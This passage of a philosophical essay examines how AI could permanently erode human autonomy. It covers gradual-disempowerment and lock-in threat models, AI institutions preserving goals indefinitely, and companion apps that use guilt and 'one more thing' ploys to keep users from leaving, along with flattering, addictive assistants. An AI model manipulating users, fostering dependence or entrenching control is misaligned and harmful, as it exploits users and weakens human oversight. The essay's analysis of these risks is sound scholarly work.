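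Another repair counts only the desires that people would have if they knew all the relevant facts. It is meant to handle cases like that of an orphan raised in a monastery, who chooses to remain a monk because he can't imagine life as a cook or a gardener. But people may keep a desire even after they learn the facts. The philosopher John Rawls imagined a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. Similarly, a fully informed resident might still want her assistant to choose her husband.

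A third repair counts only desires that someone would have in every future under comparison. This excludes any desire that the AI created, but it also excludes desires that people develop as they grow up. If a boy wants to be a firefighter but would naturally grow up to want to teach, his later desire to teach doesn't count. For people whom assistants have shaped since infancy, few desires might count besides those for food, drink and company, all of which the town satisfies.

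These repairs fail for the same reason. Desire theorists judge a life by the person's own desires, so they need to know which desires count when the life has changed them. The two versions of Bob, who disagreed about conspiracy theories, raised this problem too.

On an objective list theory, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Friendship and knowledge are common entries, and many philosophers add autonomy. This is the easiest way to defend premise 3, because a resident without autonomy lacks something good however she feels about it. But listing autonomy as a good doesn't determine how much it is worth. The residents may have more friendship and pleasure than their grandparents did, and someone who values those highly enough could accept that losing autonomy harms the residents and still consider the town an improvement.

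Critics call such theories elitist because they imply that something people don't want would be good for them. As a compromise, some philosophers hold that the goods on the list benefit only people who appreciate them. On that view, forcing independence on a resident who hates it would do her no good. But she may still have lost something by growing up in the town, because with a different upbringing she would have had autonomy and loved it.

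### The experience machine in reverse

The best-known argument that pleasure is not enough comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted, such as writing a great novel or making friends, while you floated in a tank believing it was all real. Nozick thought people should refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things, not just feel as if they are doing them.

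The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that most people refuse the machine, with 84% preferring reality in one experiment and 71% in another. The usual argument is that the value of contact with reality in itself best explains these refusals, but there are other explanations. About a third of those who refused in the first experiment ignored some of the story's conditions, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. People may also just prefer the life they already have.

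To test this, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the story. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man comes to your door, tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you want to be unplugged. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, reports that only 3 of 24 students chose reality when told their real life was in a maximum-security prison. That result is weak evidence, because people have good reason to avoid prison whatever they think of reality. Better evidence comes from a version that emphasised how unfamiliar people's real lives would be, without describing anything as bad as prison. In that version, 59% of De Brigard's students stayed in the machine, as did 71% of a more varied group in a similar experiment by Basil Smith. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*,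 still attributes much of the resistance to plugging in to attachment to the status quo and dislike of risk.

Weijers tried to remove this bias by asking students what a stranger called Boris should do, in a story where neither life was the familiar one. The share choosing reality was about 40 percentage points lower than the 84% for Nozick's story, leaving opinion almost evenly split, which is not strong evidence for or against hedonism.

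A change in the wording of the Boris story is more relevant to autonomy. In the 2011 version, people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, and just over 60% of students thought Boris should connect. In the 2012 version, people in the machine only felt as if they made autonomous decisions, and a little over half of students still thought he should connect. The comparison is rough because the students were different each year and other details changed too. But it gives no sign that most people think real autonomy should never be given up for other benefits.

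The contented town is also less disturbing than the machine because nothing in it is fake. The residents have real spouses and jobs, so the only part of Nozick's objection that applies to them is that people want to do things for themselves. Attachment to the status quo could explain both why people today recoil from the town and why its residents would recoil from our lives, so their testimony is no more reliable than ours.

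Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* is a closer match, since its citizens live in the real world and like it. When one of them, Lenina, hears a friend wish for freedom, she replies that she is free, "free to have the most wonderful time". Most readers are horrified, but Huxley gave them many reasons to be. His world state stunts some embryos to produce a servant class, and gives babies electric shocks to make them hate books and flowers. Readers who object to these practices might object much less to a town without them.

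### Krook's conservatorship

*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) argues that people could lose their autonomy to an AI that always acts in their best interests. As AI becomes better than people at making decisions, anyone who insists on deciding for themselves gets worse results, so people hand over more decisions. Institutions come to prefer the AI's judgment, and skills such as critical thinking fade from lack of use. Eventually all of humanity is in something like a conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a judge gives a guardian control over someone's money, property and life choices. Krook thinks this would be a harm "for which no reward can adequately compensate".

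Krook's main example is the singer Britney Spears, whose father controlled her finances, work and daily schedule under a conservatorship that lasted from 2008 to 2021. She told a judge, "I just want my life back." Her case shows how painful losing control of one's life can be, but unlike the contented residents, she knew what she had lost and wanted it back.

Krook uses the example of the "happy slave" to address people who don't object to losing autonomy. In the 1850s, defenders of American slavery such as George Fitzhugh claimed that enslaved people were happy, and that food and shelter made up for their lack of freedom. But Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that slaves "sing most when they are most unhappy". From this, Krook concludes that people without freedom cannot be truly happy.

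Douglass's reply doesn't support that conclusion. He was correcting visitors who heard enslaved people singing in the fields and thought they were happy, when in fact they were miserable. That is a good reason to distrust any powerful group that reports how happy its dependants are, including a company that quotes its users' ratings. But it can't settle what to think about people who really are happy, as the contented residents are by stipulation. If Krook were right that nobody can be happy without freedom, the contented case would be impossible, and there would be no need to claim that its rewards are inadequate.

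Slavery also involved far more than a loss of autonomy. Owners whipped people, sold their children and forced them to work without pay. The analogy has moral force partly because of these harms, none of which occur in the contented town.

A better version of the analogy uses another idea in Krook's paper, that a free person is not subject to someone else's arbitrary power. An enslaved man whose kind owner gives him everything he asks for is still unfree, because the owner could change his mind. The contented residents are in a similar position. If whoever controls the assistants decided to use the town for some other purpose, the council would approve the plan. The residents are dependent however they feel about it, so people who care about freedom have a reason to object to the town even if the assistants never do anything wrong.

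The claim that no reward can compensate for losing autonomy is too strong. People often accept small risks to their autonomy, such as when they have a general anaesthetic for a knee operation despite a tiny chance of lasting brain damage. If nothing could compensate for losing autonomy, a better knee would not justify even that tiny risk.

The claim that losing one's freedom outweighs every benefit is also hard to reconcile with the rest of Krook's argument. He writes that obeying the AI would lead to a better life but take away one's freedom, and that deciding for oneself would become illogical. But if the loss outweighs every benefit, obeying leads to a worse life, and refusing is logical. Premise 3 needs only the weaker claim that the loss is serious.

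### Culture, delegation and paternalism

One reply to premise 3 is that nobody chooses their own starting point. Parents, priests, schools and advertisers shape everyone's preferences, and Christman agrees that no person is "self-made". If outside influence were enough to destroy autonomy, no one would ever have had any. This reply is especially strong for the contented residents. The assistants raised them, as parents raised their grandparents, so unlike Beth they had no earlier values for anyone to erase.

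This shows that influence alone can't be the problem, but it doesn't show that all influences are alike. A child usually hears her mother, teacher and friends disagree, and may learn to think for herself by taking sides. If everyone uses an AI assistant from the same company, she may never hear a serious disagreement. Most parents also want their children to manage without them one day, while a company that earns money when people use its assistant has a reason to keep them dependent on it.

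A second reply is that people can use their autonomy to hand over decisions. Reath (1998), in *Normative dimensions of autonomy*, points out that the usual conceptions of autonomy are compatible with taking on binding obligations after critical reflection. Someone who wants to reach the hospital safely may do best to let a machine drive. Krook cites insurance data in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. A passenger in a self-driving car still chooses the destination and has more time for things she cares about.

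But Krook imagines a car that refuses to take its passenger to her best friend's birthday party because it is raining. She has lost more than the chore of driving, because the car decides for her whether the party is worth the risk. Delegation serves people's own ends as long as they can set those ends, tell whether the delegate is serving them and take back the decision. The founders of the contented town may have been able to do all this. Their grandchildren can't judge what the assistants propose or manage without the assistants, so it is misleading to say that they delegate anything.

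The third reply is that overriding contented people for their own good would be paternalistic. The residents have sincerely told visitors what they want. Premise 3 can make the paternalism worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, autonomy protects a person from unchecked paternalism, whereas people who lack it, such as young children, invite it. A reformer who declares that the residents are not autonomous has therefore removed their main defence against her. She could put the town under her own conservatorship until its people wanted what she thought they should want.

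That is a strong argument against forcing the residents to change, but a weaker one against premise 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on well-being notes that a theory of what is good for people has no direct moral implications. Someone can therefore believe that the residents are missing something important and that nobody may force it on them. Choosing not to build the town also overrides nobody, because people today would be deciding about their own future and their children's upbringing, as every generation must.

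### Legitimate and illegitimate change

If all preferences have outside causes, something other than outside influence must distinguish a good teacher from a brainwasher. The difference can't be whether people approve of their new values afterwards, because Beth approved of hers and the contented residents approve of theirs. It can't be the content of the new values either. A brainwasher could make someone generous, and Chuck's terrible values are his own because he became a murderer through his own deliberate efforts.

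*On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* describes a more promising approach, based on whether a change "bypasses" people's capacities to assess, endorse and sustain their values. The psychologists who rewired Beth bypassed these capacities, which an argument would have engaged. Rival theories that focus on the manipulator fit the contented case badly because nobody set out to make the residents compliant. Beth would also have lost her old values if a lightning strike had given her the same new ones.

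The bypassing test doesn't work well for infants, because they don't yet have the capacities in question and every parent would count as bypassing them. For children, a better test is whether an influence helps those capacities develop. A tutor who gives a bored child a love of geometry passes if the child also learns to compare geometry with other pursuits and can later give it up. The assistants in the contented town fail because the adults they raised can't find the flaw in a proposal.

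The test can also be too demanding. People fall in love, lose their faith or take up an instrument without assessing the change. *Autonomy and History* makes a similar objection to two historical theories. One requires a desire to have proper origins, and the other requires the person to have deliberately decided that the desire is worth keeping and acting on. The paper argues that many autonomous desires fail one or both requirements. Instead of asking whether people examined a change at the time, it may be better to ask whether they could still examine and reverse it, as someone who took up an instrument on a whim could.

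A change is legitimate to the extent that it leaves people able to understand what changed them, compare the result with real alternatives and reverse the change. People will disagree about how much of each is enough. Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct answer to which preferences an AI should serve when a person's preferences change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another in acceptable ways without a complete theory of how to do it.

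By this standard, the change in the contented town is illegitimate, and it is reasonable to think that it leaves the residents worse off. But a hedonist can disagree without contradiction, and no survey or experiment could prove the hedonist wrong, so Premise 3 is a plausible value judgment.

### A loss that nobody feels

Even if losing autonomy makes the residents worse off, it does not make them suffer. On an objective list theory, the harm is that they lack something good. On a desire theory, the clearest victims may be the grandparents, if they wanted independent descendants and didn't get them. But a frustrated desire need not hurt, and someone who has died can't feel it. On a hedonist theory, losing autonomy is not a harm if it causes no pain and takes away no pleasure.

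## Whether the change could become permanent

Premise 4 is that the loss of autonomy becomes permanent. People who have stopped running their own lives might start again, just as societies have recovered from dictators and famines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over civilization's direction and have no realistic means of ever getting it back. The contented residents meet the first condition, but they meet the second only if something would stop all their descendants from learning to manage without the assistants.

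### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and states for good, even if no AI system ever plots to seize power. Their argument has six claims:

1. Governments, markets and other large systems serve human preferences fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
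2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need human labour and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
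6. If they all drift together, people end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive.

The second claim matters most. A government that lives on income tax needs healthy, educated and employed citizens, whatever its leaders think of them. Oil-rich "rentier states" depend less on their citizens' taxes, so rulers can pay off the elite and the army and listen less to everyone else. If AI companies paid most of the tax and machines did most of the policing, every government could behave this way. Governments could also replace soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, with machines built to always obey.

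Oil wealth doesn't always have this effect, though. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive even when a state depends less on its citizens' taxes.

The fifth claim is a reason to doubt that a healthy state could repair a failing economy. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government replaces the lost wages with monthly payments. People could still buy food, but they would depend on the state instead of funding it, which would give the state more power over them. Companies can also use their wealth to change the law, as tobacco companies did for decades.

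Sharma and colleagues suggest that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If team members let the AI's values replace their own and the teams still work faster, important work could drift away from human values while people are still officially doing it.

### Culture without human hosts

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as an evolutionary process in which ideas and customs spread or die out. Some spread because they help people, like recipes or ways to settle quarrels, and others because they exploit human weaknesses. Until now, they have all needed people to adopt them and pass them on, which limited the harm they could do. A community with ruinous customs tended to lose out to its neighbours, and its customs disappeared with it. The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect that relied on converts and adopted children for new members, have dwindled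 to a handful.

AI could remove this limit because machines too can create, select and spread ideas. A creed that ruined its followers could keep circulating after they were gone. Machines can also do the work that a failing community no longer does for itself. In the past, if nobody in a town could run the waterworks, the residents would have had to learn quickly or move away. In the contented case, the assistants run the waterworks, so the residents' helplessness doesn't put the town at a disadvantage.

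Kulveit and colleagues give an early example of an idea that spreads easily through machines. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a moody and occasionally hostile character called Sydney. Users shared the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, and companies now usually train their products not to imitate it.

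AI could also speed up cultural change. Companies already test which version of a headline or video holds attention longest. With AI, they could test stories, ideologies and artificial friends in the same way, faster than people learn to resist the results. Societies took years to become wary of spam and online radicalization.

The old limit was always loose. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for roughly a thousand years because the practice crippled girls without destroying the communities that did it. Removing the limit would therefore matter most for customs that once destroyed the communities that adopted them, such as complete dependence on machines.

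### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In relative disempowerment, people remain prosperous but lose their share of influence. If the economy grew 200-fold while people's share of spending fell from 100% to 1%, they would be twice as rich but have almost no say in what the economy produced. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways flourishing although they have little power in the states around them.

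In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs. AI systems might outbid them for land and energy, or states might come to treat them as a nuisance. This version matters most for premise 5, because it could involve great suffering.

The contented case is an extreme form of relative disempowerment. It may be easier to reverse than absolute disempowerment because the residents still have food, time and safety, but they have much less reason to try. Kulveit and colleagues would still count it as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer choose how to use its resources.

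### Voting, buying and forgetting

People whose preferences have changed can make the change last through ordinary choices. Suppose one company sells an AI assistant that makes decisions for its owner, and another sells one that helps its owner learn to make them. Customers who grew up with the first kind find the second tiresome, so the second company closes and the next generation never sees its product. Voters with the same tastes would reject a politician who promised to make life less convenient. Reward lock-in, in which an AI system preserves the preferences it was trained to satisfy, could also make the change last in each customer.

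Losing skills makes the change harder to reverse. According to *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), the loss of skills that Krook describes could reinforce itself in government. Officials delegate to AI because human deliberation seems slow and expensive, and as people's judgment declines, delegating more looks reasonable. Eventually people would still have the right to vote but would no longer understand decisions well enough to contest them.

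*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) applies similar reasoning to one user and an AI system that can only give advice. The system gains influence as the user checks its advice less. Suppose 1% of its answers are harmful and the user catches every harmful answer they check. In 1,000 answers, a user who checks 90% will act on one harmful answer, and a user who checks 10% will act on nine. The answers are no worse, so a safety test of single answers at launch would miss the change.

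But people can recover lost skills if they have records and a reason to try. Jewish communities revived Hebrew as an everyday spoken language after well over a thousand years in which hardly anyone grew up speaking it. A baby born in the contented town could learn to plan a month as easily as a baby born today, but the residents have lost the motive to teach her.

### When models and users learn from each other

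Chatbots and their users might also lock in views by reinforcing each other, as Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. People tell a chatbot what they think, and developers train later versions on human data that includes those views. The chatbot then repeats the views to people, who mistake the repetition for independent confirmation and become more confident in them.

In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate the same unknown number. At each step, every person makes an imperfect measurement and also hears the AI's estimate, which the AI has formed by combining theirs. The AI gives each person's estimate a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's estimate a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's estimate as much as one's own. The group settles on a false answer if

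(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left side is the amount of confidence that returns to the AI for each unit it sends out. With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, it is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, so each round trip quadruples the AI's confidence without new evidence. New measurements add confidence much more slowly and soon have almost no effect, so the group never corrects its early errors. If the left side is below 1, the returning confidence shrinks with each round trip and everyone eventually reaches the truth.

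With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to produce a false consensus. Popular chatbots have far more users, but Qiu and colleagues note that trust tends to shrink as groups grow. The model also assumes that people never realise the AI is repeating their own views. It covers only beliefs that can be true or false, so it can't show whether a population that comes to share the same values is mistaken.

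Qiu and colleagues then ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played an authority that read everyone's opinions and announced a combined view. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for the young, the group converged on an extreme position. But the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence that might change their minds.

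The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed about 840,000 conversations between 167,000 people and ChatGPT models over a year, measuring how varied the ideas in people's messages were, mainly on morality, politics and religion. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downward after each of the three model updates they could test. But over the whole period, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. When they followed the heaviest 1% of users individually, all six measures suggested that updates reduced variety, but only two results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. People may have asked the newer versions about a narrower range of subjects without changing their views.

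A personal assistant could cause a similar problem for one user by relying on an outdated picture of what that user values. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model this with three quantities. V is the user's values, M is the assistant's picture of those values, and E is the values that would best suit current conditions. Leaving out random changes and the influence of other people, the equations for each step are

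change in M = λ(V − M)
change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

Here λ is how fast the assistant updates its picture, α is how strongly it pulls the user toward that picture, and w is how fast the user learns from experience. If conditions change by a constant v at each step, the user's values end up behind them by (v/w) × (1 + α/λ).

Suppose conditions move one point a year and the user closes a fifth of the gap each year. Without an assistant, the gap settles at 5 points. With an assistant whose α is 0.3 and λ is 0.1, it settles at 5 × (1 + 3) = 20 points.

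In these equations the assistant delays the user's adjustment to changing conditions but doesn't prevent it. If conditions settled down, a user who was still learning from experience would catch up. Permanent lock-in would require something to stop that learning, such as an assistant that shields its user from unpleasant facts. Tomašev and colleagues also describe "trust traps", in which people keep using an assistant because it shares their values, even though both they and the assistant have lost touch with the world around them.

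### Keeping a goal for a million years

A loss of autonomy is permanent only if no later generation recovers it. If each generation in the contented town has a 1% chance of regaining its autonomy, the town has a 37% chance of remaining dependent for 100 generations, or about 2,500 years, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of remaining dependent for 1,000 generations. The chance of recovery would have to be about 1 in 46,000 per generation for the town to have an even chance of remaining dependent for 800,000 years, which is more than 100 times as long as any human government has lasted.

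Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could preserve almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Human institutions change because their members die and their successors interpret the rules differently. An institution run by AI could store its goals digitally, keep many copies and correct any errors in them. When a new situation arose, it could consult an unaltered copy of the original system.

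This is a claim about what is technically possible. Someone would still have to build such an institution and give it enough power to defeat every rival. The residents of the contented town might vote for a system that keeps things as they are and that no later vote can overrule, even though none of them wants to rule forever.

Holden Karnofsky used lock-in to argue that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, published on Cold Takes, he lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his argument and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

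### Values that never settle

The opposite worry is that human values will keep changing until nothing we care about is left. This could happen even if AI systems faithfully serve human wishes. Advanced AI could bring very persuasive media, drugs that raise or lower particular desires, genetic engineering and devices that connect to the brain. People would use these to change what they want, AI systems would help them satisfy their new desires, and those desires would guide the next round of changes.

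Most people might approve of each step of the change. But if each generation kept 95% of the previous generation's values and never recovered the rest, only about 8% of the original values would remain after 50 generations. People by then might be as satisfied as the contented residents while caring about things that seem worthless to us.

A well-designed AI system might prevent this by foreseeing where a series of small changes to people's preferences would lead and warning them before the first one. But it would also have to allow changes for the better, as when a man stops despising foreigners after he gets to know some.

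Drift differs from lock-in because the world keeps changing. It could still cause a permanent loss, since values that can change in countless directions are unlikely to return to where they began. But drift also makes the contented town less likely to last, because its residents' descendants might come to want independence.

### Davidson's objections

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* contains the most detailed criticism of Kulveit and colleagues. Davidson accepts that culture could change in dangerous ways once societies no longer need human labour, but he doubts that all of humanity would lose power unless AI systems were misaligned.

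Davidson's first objection is that even if people earned no wages, some would still own companies, land and shares, and AI could invest on their behalf. If competition pushed the AI systems' own wages down to the cost of running them, the systems would have nothing left to save. Governments could also tax the systems. Davidson expects wealth to become extremely concentrated but to remain owned by humans.

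Wealthy people would then continue to steer demand, even if machines produced most books and films and provided most friendships. Davidson also expects people to learn from one another's mistakes. Someone who wastes their life on an addictive product would visibly do badly and lose status and influence. Others, including later generations, would copy people who use AI in ways that help them flourish.

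This is a strong objection to the compulsive case, at least in its early stages, because seeing sleepless and miserable users puts other people off the product. It is weaker against the contented case, because the town's most dependent residents have enjoyable jobs and happy marriages, and a neighbour who copies people who flourish will copy them.

In the comments, a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replied that culture largely determines what consumers want, so whoever produces most culture can influence demand. Poorly paid people abroad who run anonymous accounts already influence American political debate and some of its richest participants. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that produce culture. But owners don't always use such systems for anyone's good, and another reply pointed out that people already produce clickbait for money.

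The paper also argues that formal ownership may not guarantee control. Britain's tax office, for example, collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has little say in how the government uses it. Another commenter objected that British kings lost their power through rebellion, execution and the threat of more of both. That history is weaker evidence that control can be lost quietly than the tax office example suggests.

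Davidson also thinks people can deal with slow problems as they appear, because they will understand gradual disempowerment better once it has started and will have powerful AI to help them. Leaders of the main countries and companies would have truthful AI advisers and strong reasons to cooperate. If AI systems were only slightly misaligned, millions of them could work on fixing the problem. Davidson adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good for people, because people are often selfish and incompetent.

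*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including those of Kulveit and colleagues and of Krook, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. A war, a chip shortage or a public revolt could halt the change long before it became permanent.

The main reply is that leaders often ignore good advice. Competition may also push them to accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a century and their AI systems then take over. Davidson concedes that advisers are less likely to warn about a future that falls far short of what was possible than about one in which everyone dies. This concession is important for premise 4 because the contented case is the kind of future that advisers might not warn about.

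Davidson also makes the strongest version of the argument he can. In it, companies sell AI that flatters people and becomes subtly more addictive. Customers stop wanting to hear the truth about where this leads, and they treat warnings as attacks on their way of life. Truthful AI makes developers look bad, so they stop offering it on some topics. Davidson found this argument more convincing than he had expected, but he still thinks change on that scale is unlikely. He notes that radical cultural change often happens because older people die, and fewer would die if AI greatly extended their lives.

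Davidson guesses that total human disempowerment despite a solution to the technical problem of alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. But premise 4 doesn't require everyone to lose power. If a few owners kept control and billions of other people permanently lost the ability to direct their own lives, Davidson would call it concentration of power. His estimate is therefore a much stronger reason to expect that somebody will remain in charge than that ordinary people will keep their autonomy.

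### Chatbot laws as a test of correction

Chatbot laws are an early test of whether societies can fix these problems as they appear. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, 2025 was the first year several American states introduced or passed bills specifically on chatbots. California and New York have since gone much further. The European Union's ban on manipulative AI is older and broader.

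| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Main rules on influence | Who it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Chatbots must disclose that they are AI; known minors get a reminder to take a break every three hours | Everyone, with extra rules for minors |
| California SB 1119 ("Adam's Law") | Signed September 10, 2026; most duties start July 1, 2027 | Risk assessments and independent audits; long-term memory off by default | Children, and everyone else if the company doesn't determine users' ages |
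| New York S9051B | Signed October 28, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Bans twelve categories of "unsafe" features | Under-18s and users whose age the company hasn't checked |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | The ban has applied since February 2, 2025 | Bans manipulation that distorts people's decisions and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm | Everyone |

New York's law on chatbots and children comes closest to regulating preference shaping. It restricts simulated emotions, flattery and the use of things a child has confided earlier (Brinsa, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, 2026). The sponsor's memo describes chatbots that pretend to be sad when a young user leaves, so that guilt will keep them talking. The law covers many general assistants and products sold as companions. The maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation (Bot Mutiny, *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot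 Features for Minors*, 2026). If a court counted each affected child as one violation, a company that broke the rules with 10,000 children could owe $250 million. Penalties could also include shutting the chatbot down (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that a new California statute replaces SB 243's rules for minors, including the break reminders, with stricter ones only months after SB 243 took effect. The new statute also covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, even if the company designed it for something else. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the same package of bills limits chatbot sessions.

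This speed supports Davidson's view that people can respond to gradual problems. But most of the new duties have not started yet, so it is too early to know whether they work. States have also used older laws. Levy reports that in October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults.

McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are also trying to get states to exempt some of their key products from chatbot laws. This is a small example of Kulveit and colleagues' fifth claim, that economic power can weaken a state's ability to correct the economy.

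Even if a companion chatbot company gives up its product, a buyer could use its chat records to learn what keeps lonely people talking. Character.AI, for example, planned to auction its platform on December 1, 2026, along with the private chats of more than 21 million American accounts. More than 2.1 million of these accounts belonged to minors, according to the California Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). A bipartisan coalition of 42 attorneys general opposed the plan.

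All these laws work best when someone has visibly suffered. SB 243 lets people sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but only if they have been injured under the law, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The EU ban allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It covers techniques that distort behaviour, even if that was not their purpose, and according to its preamble, harm can build up over time. A regulator could use it against the company in the compulsive case. The case of the contented residents would be much harder, because nobody deceives them and they have no injury that a court would recognise.

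The American laws mostly leave adults free to choose a flattering AI companion. But because they focus on children, they may do more to prevent permanent change than their narrow scope suggests. People who reach eighteen without such a companion know from experience what life is like without one, unlike the residents of the contented town.

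## How a loss of autonomy could lead to suffering on a vast scale

Premise 5 is that the loss of autonomy brings about suffering on an astronomical scale. People who no longer direct their own lives might crave something that makes them miserable, or go without food and shelter because they are of no use to anyone. They might live in comfort while other minds suffer and no one objects. Or a powerful AI might keep them alive but alter them to suit itself. The scale depends mostly on who suffers. Ten billion miserable people on one planet would not meet most definitions of an s-risk unless their misery lasted tens of thousands of years.

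### Craving without enjoyment

The distinction between wanting and liking, which researchers have used to study AI companions, comes partly from experiments on rats. In the 1980s, most neuroscientists thought the brain chemical dopamine caused pleasure, so the psychologist Kent Berridge and his colleagues expected rats without it to stop enjoying sugar. When they destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains, the rats stopped eating or seeking any reward of their own accord. But the rats still licked their lips as usual when the researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths, a sign that they liked sugar even though they no longer wanted it.

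According to *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024), repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems react more and more strongly to anything they associate with the drug. They want the drug more, while their enjoyment of it stays the same or declines, and the change can last for years after they quit. This wanting is an urge that someone can feel while sincerely hoping to stop. In one experiment, cocaine users kept choosing a button that gave a dose too weak to feel, even though they insisted that the button did nothing.

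Rats can be made to want something that only hurts them. Researchers stimulated part of some rats' brains whenever the animals encountered an electrified rod. The rats then touched the rod repeatedly and climbed over a barrier to reach it, even though the shocks were still unpleasant. Robinson and Berridge think a few extreme human addictions may work similarly.

The compulsive case is therefore biologically possible, and it may not require a drug. Compulsive gamblers' brains overreact to gambling cues much as drug addicts' brains do to drug cues. Uncertainty can make the urge stronger, since rats find a cue more attractive when food follows it half the time than when food always follows it. A company that trained an assistant only to increase return visits might therefore end up with one that comforts users unpredictably.

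Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, suggest other ways an AI companion could trap its user. It doesn't age or move away, so the relationship has no natural end. It may act hurt when the user spends time with other people. Its designers may give users what they want now rather than what they want to want, like someone who hands a cigarette to a friend who is trying to quit. Knox and colleagues offer these as hypotheses to test, but users of the companion app Replika already report feeling guilty about "abandoning" their companions.

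Some apps try to stop people from leaving. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers said goodbye 1,000 times to characters on five companion apps, and 37% of the replies used guilt, pressure or some other manipulative tactic. In an experiment with 1,161 adults, the most effective reply was a promise of "one more thing" before the person left. People who got it stayed for another 98 seconds on average, compared with 16 seconds after an ordinary goodbye. In a second experiment, this reply made people more curious than an ordinary goodbye did, but it didn't make them expect to enjoy the rest of the conversation more.

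Staying a little longer without extra enjoyment is far from misery, though, and contented users may be easier to keep than miserable ones. When the researchers asked other people to imagine getting each reply, the needy and controlling replies raised intention to quit the app from 46 to between 70 and 74 on a 100-point scale. The promise of one more thing did not raise it. A system trained to keep users for years would probably favour such promises, or simply be pleasant. It might not need to be warm, since participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues found the cold, formal models more engaging as the weeks went by.

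This objection assumes that unhappy users can leave. In the compulsive case they depend on the assistant for wages and medicine, so the company loses little by making them miserable. But it would gain from their misery only if whatever brings people back most often also makes them unhappy.

People also differ in how easily they become addicted. Only 25% to 40% of those who try heroin become addicted, and many people who abuse drugs in their twenties stop by their thirties or forties. For almost everyone to become a compulsive user, the assistant would have to be more addictive than heroin, perhaps by learning each person's weakness. Even then, the harm would be limited to humans on one planet, which makes compulsion a poor candidate for an s-risk.

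### People nobody needs

Kulveit and colleagues compare people who have lost all economic influence to "cattle in an industrial farm", because systems they neither understand nor control would feed and house them. These systems might stop doing it well. Suppose a family lives on a state payment of $40,000 a year and spends half of it on food, energy and housing. If the payment doubles while AI companies bid up the price of these basics fivefold, the family receives $80,000 but needs $100,000 to buy the same basics. Its members can't threaten to strike because nobody needs their work. Suppliers might also stop maintaining the farms and delivery networks that people rely on, because other customers pay more.

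The comparison with cattle is flawed in an important way, because farmers keep cattle alive, even in bad conditions, to sell the meat and milk. Nobody would have a similar reason to keep people alive if they produced nothing, so severe neglect is more likely to kill them than to make them suffer forever. Kulveit and colleagues themselves warn that disempowerment could end in human extinction.

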